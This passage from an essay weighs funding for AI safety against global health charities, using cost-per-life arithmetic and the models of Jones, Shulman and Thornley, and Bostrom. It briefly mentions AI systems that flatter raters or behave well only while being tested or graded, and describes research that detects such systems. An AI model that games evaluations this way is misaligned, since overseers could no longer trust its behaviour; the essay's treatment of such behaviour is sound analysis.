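probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with the same score each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, A has an 88% chance of being preferred.

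In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach. People could now ask for what they wanted, and businesses had a model they could more safely offer to customers. The sales that followed helped developers raise money for larger models.

Feedback training also brought safety benefits. It taught models to follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests, and it gave researchers a working system whose failures they could study. The public and governments became aware of AI's risks through popular chatbots while the systems were still fairly weak. Researchers who worked on the method gained influence inside the industry. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has since put Christiano on its board.

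Companies would probably have developed something similar before long, because customers want models that follow instructions. But a donor who uses this to excuse the faster sales can't also take full credit for the safety benefits. If companies would have developed it a year later, the researchers brought both the sales and the safety benefits forward by a year.

Whether the safety benefits of human feedback justified the commercial boost depends on which danger the donor fears most. Human feedback works best on faults that people can see. Raters may reward flattery or confident mistakes, and they can't reliably judge work they don't understand. The method therefore does much more against crude misuse than against a system that behaves well only while people are grading it. A donor who worries mainly about loss of control has good reason to think the commercial boost came too early.

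### Three questions for any proposal

Before funding a project, a donor can ask who else would pay for it and when, and whether the work changes which arrives first, the danger or the protection against it. Names and dates make the first two questions easier to answer. An applicant should be able to say which companies, agencies and foundations have seen the proposal, why they refused to fund it, and what would change their minds.

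The X-ray tool has almost no effect on the order, so the donor can judge it by how much it helps patients and how soon a company would have served them. A project to help AI agents follow long instructions does badly on all three questions, because developers already pay for such work, they want the results immediately, and a more reliable agent may bring powerful systems into use before anyone can control them.

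Research into whether a model behaves well only during tests looks much better, partly because a bad result could delay a dangerous release. But a good result from an unreliable test could persuade a company to release a dangerous model sooner. The donor should therefore ask the researchers how they will check whether their test misses anything, for example by trying it on models that another team has secretly trained to misbehave.

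## Comparing the value of one more dollar on each side

The donor needs a common unit to compare the X-ray tool with the loss-of-control research. The simplest is the number of lives saved among people alive today. This measure leaves out future generations, the most disputed part of the case for reducing long-term risk.

### The cost of saving a life

Suppose that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, the sum is:

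8.2 billion × 0.00001 = 82,000 expected lives

$1 billion / 82,000 = about $12,200 per life

The number of "expected" lives saved is an average over all possible outcomes. In 99,999 cases out of 100,000, the money makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everyone. If the same $1 billion instead lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, each expected life saved would cost about $1,220.

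Nobody has measured what the AI projects in Kenya, Nigeria or India cost per life saved, so the best benchmark for near-term giving comes from ordinary global health. GiveWell (2021), on a page it updated in November 2025, estimates that its top charities saved a life for every $3,500 to $5,500 it directed to them from 2022 to 2024. They provide malaria nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and small payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people, and AI safety does equally well if it lowers the chance of extinction by:

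200,000 / 8.2 billion = 0.000024, or 0.0024 percentage points

The donor's $10 million has to achieve only a hundredth of that, a cut of about 1 in 4 million. To meet the same standard, the X-ray tool has to prevent about 2,000 deaths.

GiveWell's figures are averages, and saving one more life may cost more than the average. GiveWell says that in 2025 it directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save 86,000 lives, or just under $5,000 per life. Those grants did about 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, giving cash to very poor people. GiveWell has since lowered the minimum for a new grant from 8 times the benchmark to 6 because it expects more money. If lives saved per dollar fall in proportion, a grant that only just qualifies saves a life for about $13,000, and AI safety would break even at 0.0009 points.

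Coefficient's standard for global health gives a higher break-even figure. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets a minimum of one year of healthy life per $100, or 10 million years per billion dollars. If the average person has 40 years left, everyone alive has 328 billion years between them. AI safety therefore breaks even if a billion dollars lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points. The two methods' results differ by a factor of three, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what AI safety money achieves.

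### What $1 billion might do to the risk

The 0.001 and 0.01 above are assumptions. Researchers can't run a trial on human extinction, and nobody knows how often past grants have prevented it.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* is one of the few published attempts to quantify risk reduction. They list measures the US government could take over ten years against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, sewage monitoring, arms control and alignment research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, with a best guess of 0.5.

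Shulman and Thornley support the lower figure with a thought experiment about an enormous number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours but differ in everything we are unsure of. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 such worlds. This is an informed judgement, and someone else could reasonably say one in 10,000.

They then ask whether the package is worth buying if future generations don't matter. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value small reductions in the risk of death, based for example on the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the package is worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit comes at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.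 About four-fifths of that goes to Americans alive today. With the best guess of 0.5 points and more typical values for the other inputs, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

This is a good argument for government spending, but it doesn't settle what a donor should do. If the package has a 0.1% chance of preventing 5 billion deaths, it saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each. On the best guess, the cost is $16,000 per life. A government that already pays millions of dollars to prevent a road death should accept either price, but a donor could save more people with the same money by buying malaria nets.

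The AI part of the package may be much better value than the rest. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. To match GiveWell's figure of $5,000 per life saved, that spending must save 2 million lives in expectation, which means cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.04 percentage points. If the whole package cuts the chance by 0.5 percentage points, the AI work needs to account for only 8% of that reduction. That seems plausible, since they use estimates of existential risk this century of 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. If the package achieves only 0.1 percentage points, the AI work needs to account for 40% of the reduction, which is harder to believe because it gets only one-fortieth of the money.

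### How much a country should spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (not the Jones who worked with Summers) also counts only people alive now in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year of GDP per person. He argues that if the danger is 20 years away, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

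Jones then builds a model to find the best amount. People divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then face a single chance of extinction. Another dollar of safety improves their odds of enjoying the rest of their lives but leaves them less to consume now. In his baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If *G* is the number of years' worth of GDP that people spend in total, then:

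chance of extinction = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^*G*

From these assumptions Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He also changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
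| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

When he drew the main assumptions at random 10 million times, the average justified spending was 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the draws justified spending at least 1%, and a third justified no spending, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

These shares look far too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. By Jones's formula, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix its units, counting ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls but only one year when calculating what people give up. With consistent units, the baseline would justify no spending, since even the first dollars would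 cost about $24 million per American life saved. The abstract of Jones's later published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

His simpler point, that people should be willing to pay a great deal for safety work that succeeds, still holds. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They find that even if the chance of doom is about 1%, the bottom of the range among AI experts, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But that figure assumes the danger is removed completely, and a donor can only fund work that has a small chance of reducing it.

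Under Jones's assumption about effectiveness, AI safety is a much worse charity than malaria nets. Spending a year of US GDP, roughly $28 trillion, would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points and save about 20 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $1.4 million each. Malaria nets save a life for less than $7,000. But Jones chose that assumption to describe spending on the scale of a whole economy. The first few billion dollars can go to the best projects, so they probably achieve far more per dollar than the first few trillion.

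### Returns in a growing field

One common way to describe diminishing returns is to assume that each doubling of a field's spending does the same amount of good. The benefit then grows with the logarithm of spending:

benefit = *k* × ln(annual spending)

benefit of one more dollar = *k* / annual spending

Here *k* measures how much the problem responds to money. When a field grows from $10 million to $1 billion a year, one more dollar does a hundredth as much good as before. In the formula grantmakers use, the share of the problem that 1% more resources would solve stays the same, and the whole drop comes from the field being less neglected.

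Using the table, a donor can try to estimate how much doubling a year's spending would have to lower extinction risk for the next dollar to do as much good as it would at GiveWell's charities, at $5,000 a life.

| Annual spending on AI safety | Cut in risk needed from a doubling |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 5.9 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 59,000 |
| $1.85 billion (the 2026 total) | 1 in 32,000 |
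| $6.84 billion (Chuzeville's base case for 2028) | 1 in 8,600 |

Ten years ago a donor needed very little faith in the research. In 2026, a donor who puts the risk of extinction at 1% must believe that doubling the budget would remove about 1/320 of that risk, which still seems modest. If the donor puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, they must believe it would remove almost a third, which is a very strong claim.

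Nobody has shown that returns to AI safety funding are logarithmic, though the assumption is convenient. A field's first grants can be worth less than later ones if there are no experienced researchers to supervise newcomers. Returns could also fall faster than the formula implies once funding outpaces the number of people able to use it. Coefficient already describes the shortage of such people as the main limit.

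Low spending can also be a sign that more money wouldn't help. Very few funders support perpetual motion machines, for example, and another dollar spent on them would achieve nothing. If experienced people have looked at a problem and decided that nothing useful can be done, its neglect is evidence that the problem is intractable. In 2016, Karnofsky found few AI safety grants ready to make, which fits this explanation for low spending.

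The objection is weaker when we know why others stayed away. Companies ignore even promising work if their rivals could copy it for free, and Russell's colleagues avoided AI risk because it sounded like science fiction. New projects appeared once money was available, which suggests that a lack of funding, and not only a lack of ideas, had held the field back. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a proposal that several well-informed safety funders have read and rejected.

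Neglectedness is also easy to overrate because it is easy to check. Adding up grants is much easier than finding out what they achieved. In a call transcribed in *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (jefftk, 2013), Karnofsky said that perhaps his favourite question was which causes were crowded, because it was "a very answerable question", though far from the only important one.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

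Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarises the earlier paper as arguing that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile in theory if they lower existential risk. If humanity could last a billion years, for example, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the future, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction.

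A stable population of 8.2 billion with 80-year lives has about 100 million births a year. Counting those people lowers the cut in risk that $1 billion must buy to match GiveWell, by an amount that depends mainly on how fast the donor discounts the future:

| Future people counted | Equivalent lives at stake | Break-even cut per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 billion | 0.0024 points |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 11.5 billion | 0.0017 points |
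| Discounted at 1% a year | 18 billion | 0.0011 points |
| Discounted at 0.1% a year | 108 billion | 0.0002 points |
| A million years with no discount | 100 trillion | 0.0000002 points |

At normal economic discount rates, future people hardly change the answer. But a 3% rate counts one life today as much as 2.6 million lives in 500 years, and it is hard to justify that merely by saying those people will be born later. A better reason to discount is that humanity may die out even if it survives AI. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, the expected future is only about 1,000 years long, as in the fourth row. The enormous numbers in the last row therefore hold only if humanity would be very safe after surviving AI.

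Some people think that creating a happy person does no good in itself, because someone who never exists doesn't miss anything. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but not for those it prevents from being born, so the first row applies. In an edited 2014 email exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, Karnofsky wrote that he valued future people as much as present ones but wasn't sure that creating a person was as good as saving one.

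Shulman and Thornley add that the argument from future people would also justify extreme policies. If it matters overwhelmingly that future people exist, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund tiny reductions in risk, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies. Voters would vote out a government that tried this. Donors don't answer to voters, but a person who finds those policies monstrous has reason to doubt the premise behind them.

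### Measured results and guesses

Near-term giving has the great advantage that people can check its results. Mass distribution of the antibiotic azithromycin cut child deaths by about 14% in a large randomised trial, and Coefficient Giving has funded a programme that gives it to infants in Burkina Faso. GiveWell warns that its estimates are "extremely rough" and that nobody should take them literally. Even so, they could be wrong by a factor of three and still be far more precise than estimates of what spending on AI risk achieves, which differ by a factor of 1,000 in this comparison. Jones's assumptions imply that $1 billion lowers extinction risk by about 0.00001 points, while the more hopeful figure given earlier was 0.01.

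In the emails, Karnofsky defended measured results. He said he had "no clue" how likely humanity was to settle the stars or how much that would be worth, and he refused to pick a number just so somebody could multiply by it. But he knew a way to do a lot of good in Africa. He wrote that if a dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week helping it, he would probably tell the dentist to spend the week working as a dentist.

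He had also argued for adjusting surprising estimates towards what is normal. For example, suppose a rough calculation makes a project look 1,000 times as good as GiveWell's charities. A donor who gives the calculation a weight of 10%, and ordinary experience of charities a weight of 90%, would expect the project to be about twice as good:

1,000^0.1 = 2

(The weights apply to the logarithm of the ratio, which suits quantities that vary by many multiples.) A large claim therefore gets little weight unless good evidence supports it. The same adjustment should make a donor cautious about the claim that weather forecasts return $100 for every dollar spent.

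Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it unreasonable to expect the charity with the best short-term record to also be the best for the distant future. Karnofsky replied that he was claiming only that someone who had studied only short-term charities should give to those until they knew more. Yudkowsky called that "way more reasonable". By 2016, Karnofsky had studied AI risk for longer and made it a priority.

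A donor who simply multiplies probabilities by stakes is also at the mercy of whoever tells the most extravagant story, such as one in which $10 gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion people. But in the survey Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI among more than 2,500 researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those researchers may be badly wrong, but 5% is not a tiny probability. The probability that the donor's own gift makes the difference is tiny, as it is for one person's vote or one household's smoke alarm. However, we can estimate how much smoke alarms help by comparing house fires with and without them, and we have no such data for donations to reduce AI risk.

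Near-term benefits may also have lasting effects. In the 2013 call, one participant suggested that GiveWell should spend less time refining its estimates of how many infants bed nets save, and more time studying how lower infant mortality affects a country after 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Healthy children might grow up to build better institutions, and a richer world might be more careful. Karnofsky agreed the question was important but feared they would "spin our wheels a lot" and end up with guesswork.

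These effects make the X-ray tool more valuable by an unknown amount, but they don't clearly favour it over the research. Economic growth could also speed up dangerous technologies, and a scientist the donor trains in AI safety will have lasting effects. Once a donor relies on what will happen in 100 years, the X-ray tool loses much of its advantage of being easy to measure.

### Lives lost to delay

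Caution has a cost if advanced AI would cure diseases. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

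(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Slides by Jones (2025) show how much such limits depend on medical progress. If AI only makes people richer, then in most of his versions people accept a risk of 2% or less, because those who are already comfortable gain little from more money. If AI also halves death rates, even a cautious person accepts a risk of 25%.

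Because waiting can make AI safer, Bostrom doesn't conclude that developers should launch immediately. In most versions of his model, the best delay is a few years at most. Developers don't need to wait long if safety work progresses very quickly, and they gain too little from a long wait if it progresses very slowly. He thinks it may often be best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years while researchers study the finished system.

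His model probably exaggerates the harm of a short pause. It assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies every year, so that people have 40 years left on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year. At the real death rate, a year's delay is worth it for people alive today if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points, and a month's delay if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.06 points. Even those figures assume that superintelligence would end most deaths as soon as it arrived, with no time needed for trials or building factories.

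Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. In an online discussion of the paper, he explained that the analysis doesn't give his overall view and might be one voice in a "moral parliament". Haggstrom rejects even that limited case. In *Full speed ahead*, he wrote that he finds Bostrom's accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he would gain more than most people from faster medical progress.

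The harm from delay gives donors reason to be wary of funding campaigns for a very long halt. It doesn't favor the X-ray tool over the research, since neither would noticeably change when superintelligence arrives. Research that makes a system safe sooner even shortens the pause people need.

### Splitting a budget between worldviews

Suppose the donor is 70% sure that only people alive today matter and 30% sure that future people matter just as much. The X-ray tool is twice as good as the research on the first view, and the research is 10,000 times as good as the tool on the second. If the donor weights each view's values by its probability, all the money goes to the research. This would be true even if the donor were only 1% sure of the second view, because the values on that view are so much larger.

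Worldview diversification avoids this by giving each view its own share of the budget, here $7 million for near-term work and $3 million for research. Each share goes to whatever looks best on that view. One justification is that two moral theories may have no common unit, so the 10,000 and the 2 can't sensibly be added. A mixed budget also limits the damage if one theory is badly mistaken. But whichever view is right, some of the money goes to a project that ranks lower on that view.

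The two views may agree in practice. If $1 billion lowers extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, AI safety research also does more for people alive today than GiveWell's charities do, and both shares should go to that research. The split matters most when the true reduction is well below 0.0024 percentage points.

Diminishing returns give a very large funder another reason to divide its money. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as it expects to commit to AI. One senior staff member sees the GiveWell grants as a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification, while another thinks the cost-effectiveness bar already captures that value. The donor's $10 million is only about 0.5% of either AI safety giving or GiveWell's expected grants for 2026, so it won't exhaust the best projects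 in either field. Diminishing returns therefore can't justify dividing it, though moral uncertainty can.

### Giving now or later

A donor who invests $10 million at 7% a year will have about $11.4 million after two years. Whether that buys more safety depends on how much others give. If the field grows from $1.85 billion to Chuzeville's $6.84 billion and returns are logarithmic, each additional dollar will do only 27% as much good as it does now, and the $11.4 million will achieve about 31% of what the $10 million could have achieved today. If the expected money never comes, the donor will lose much less by waiting.

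Shorter timelines usually strengthen the case for giving early. If there is a 20% chance each year that the decisive period for AI safety passes, an investment has to earn 25% a year to keep its expected value. Coefficient thinks near-term donors should give soon too. If AI goes well, it may make the world so much richer that fewer people need aid, and more donors may soon compete for the best health projects. If AI goes badly, money saved for future patients will be worthless.

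But a donor might still keep some money in reserve. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the first systems capable of AGI exist, when researchers can test them instead of guessing what they will be like. A reserve could pay independent teams to work during those weeks or months. It would be useful only if the teams already existed and the developer had agreed to give them access, so a donor who likes this plan has to spend some of the money now on hiring people and negotiating with the developer.
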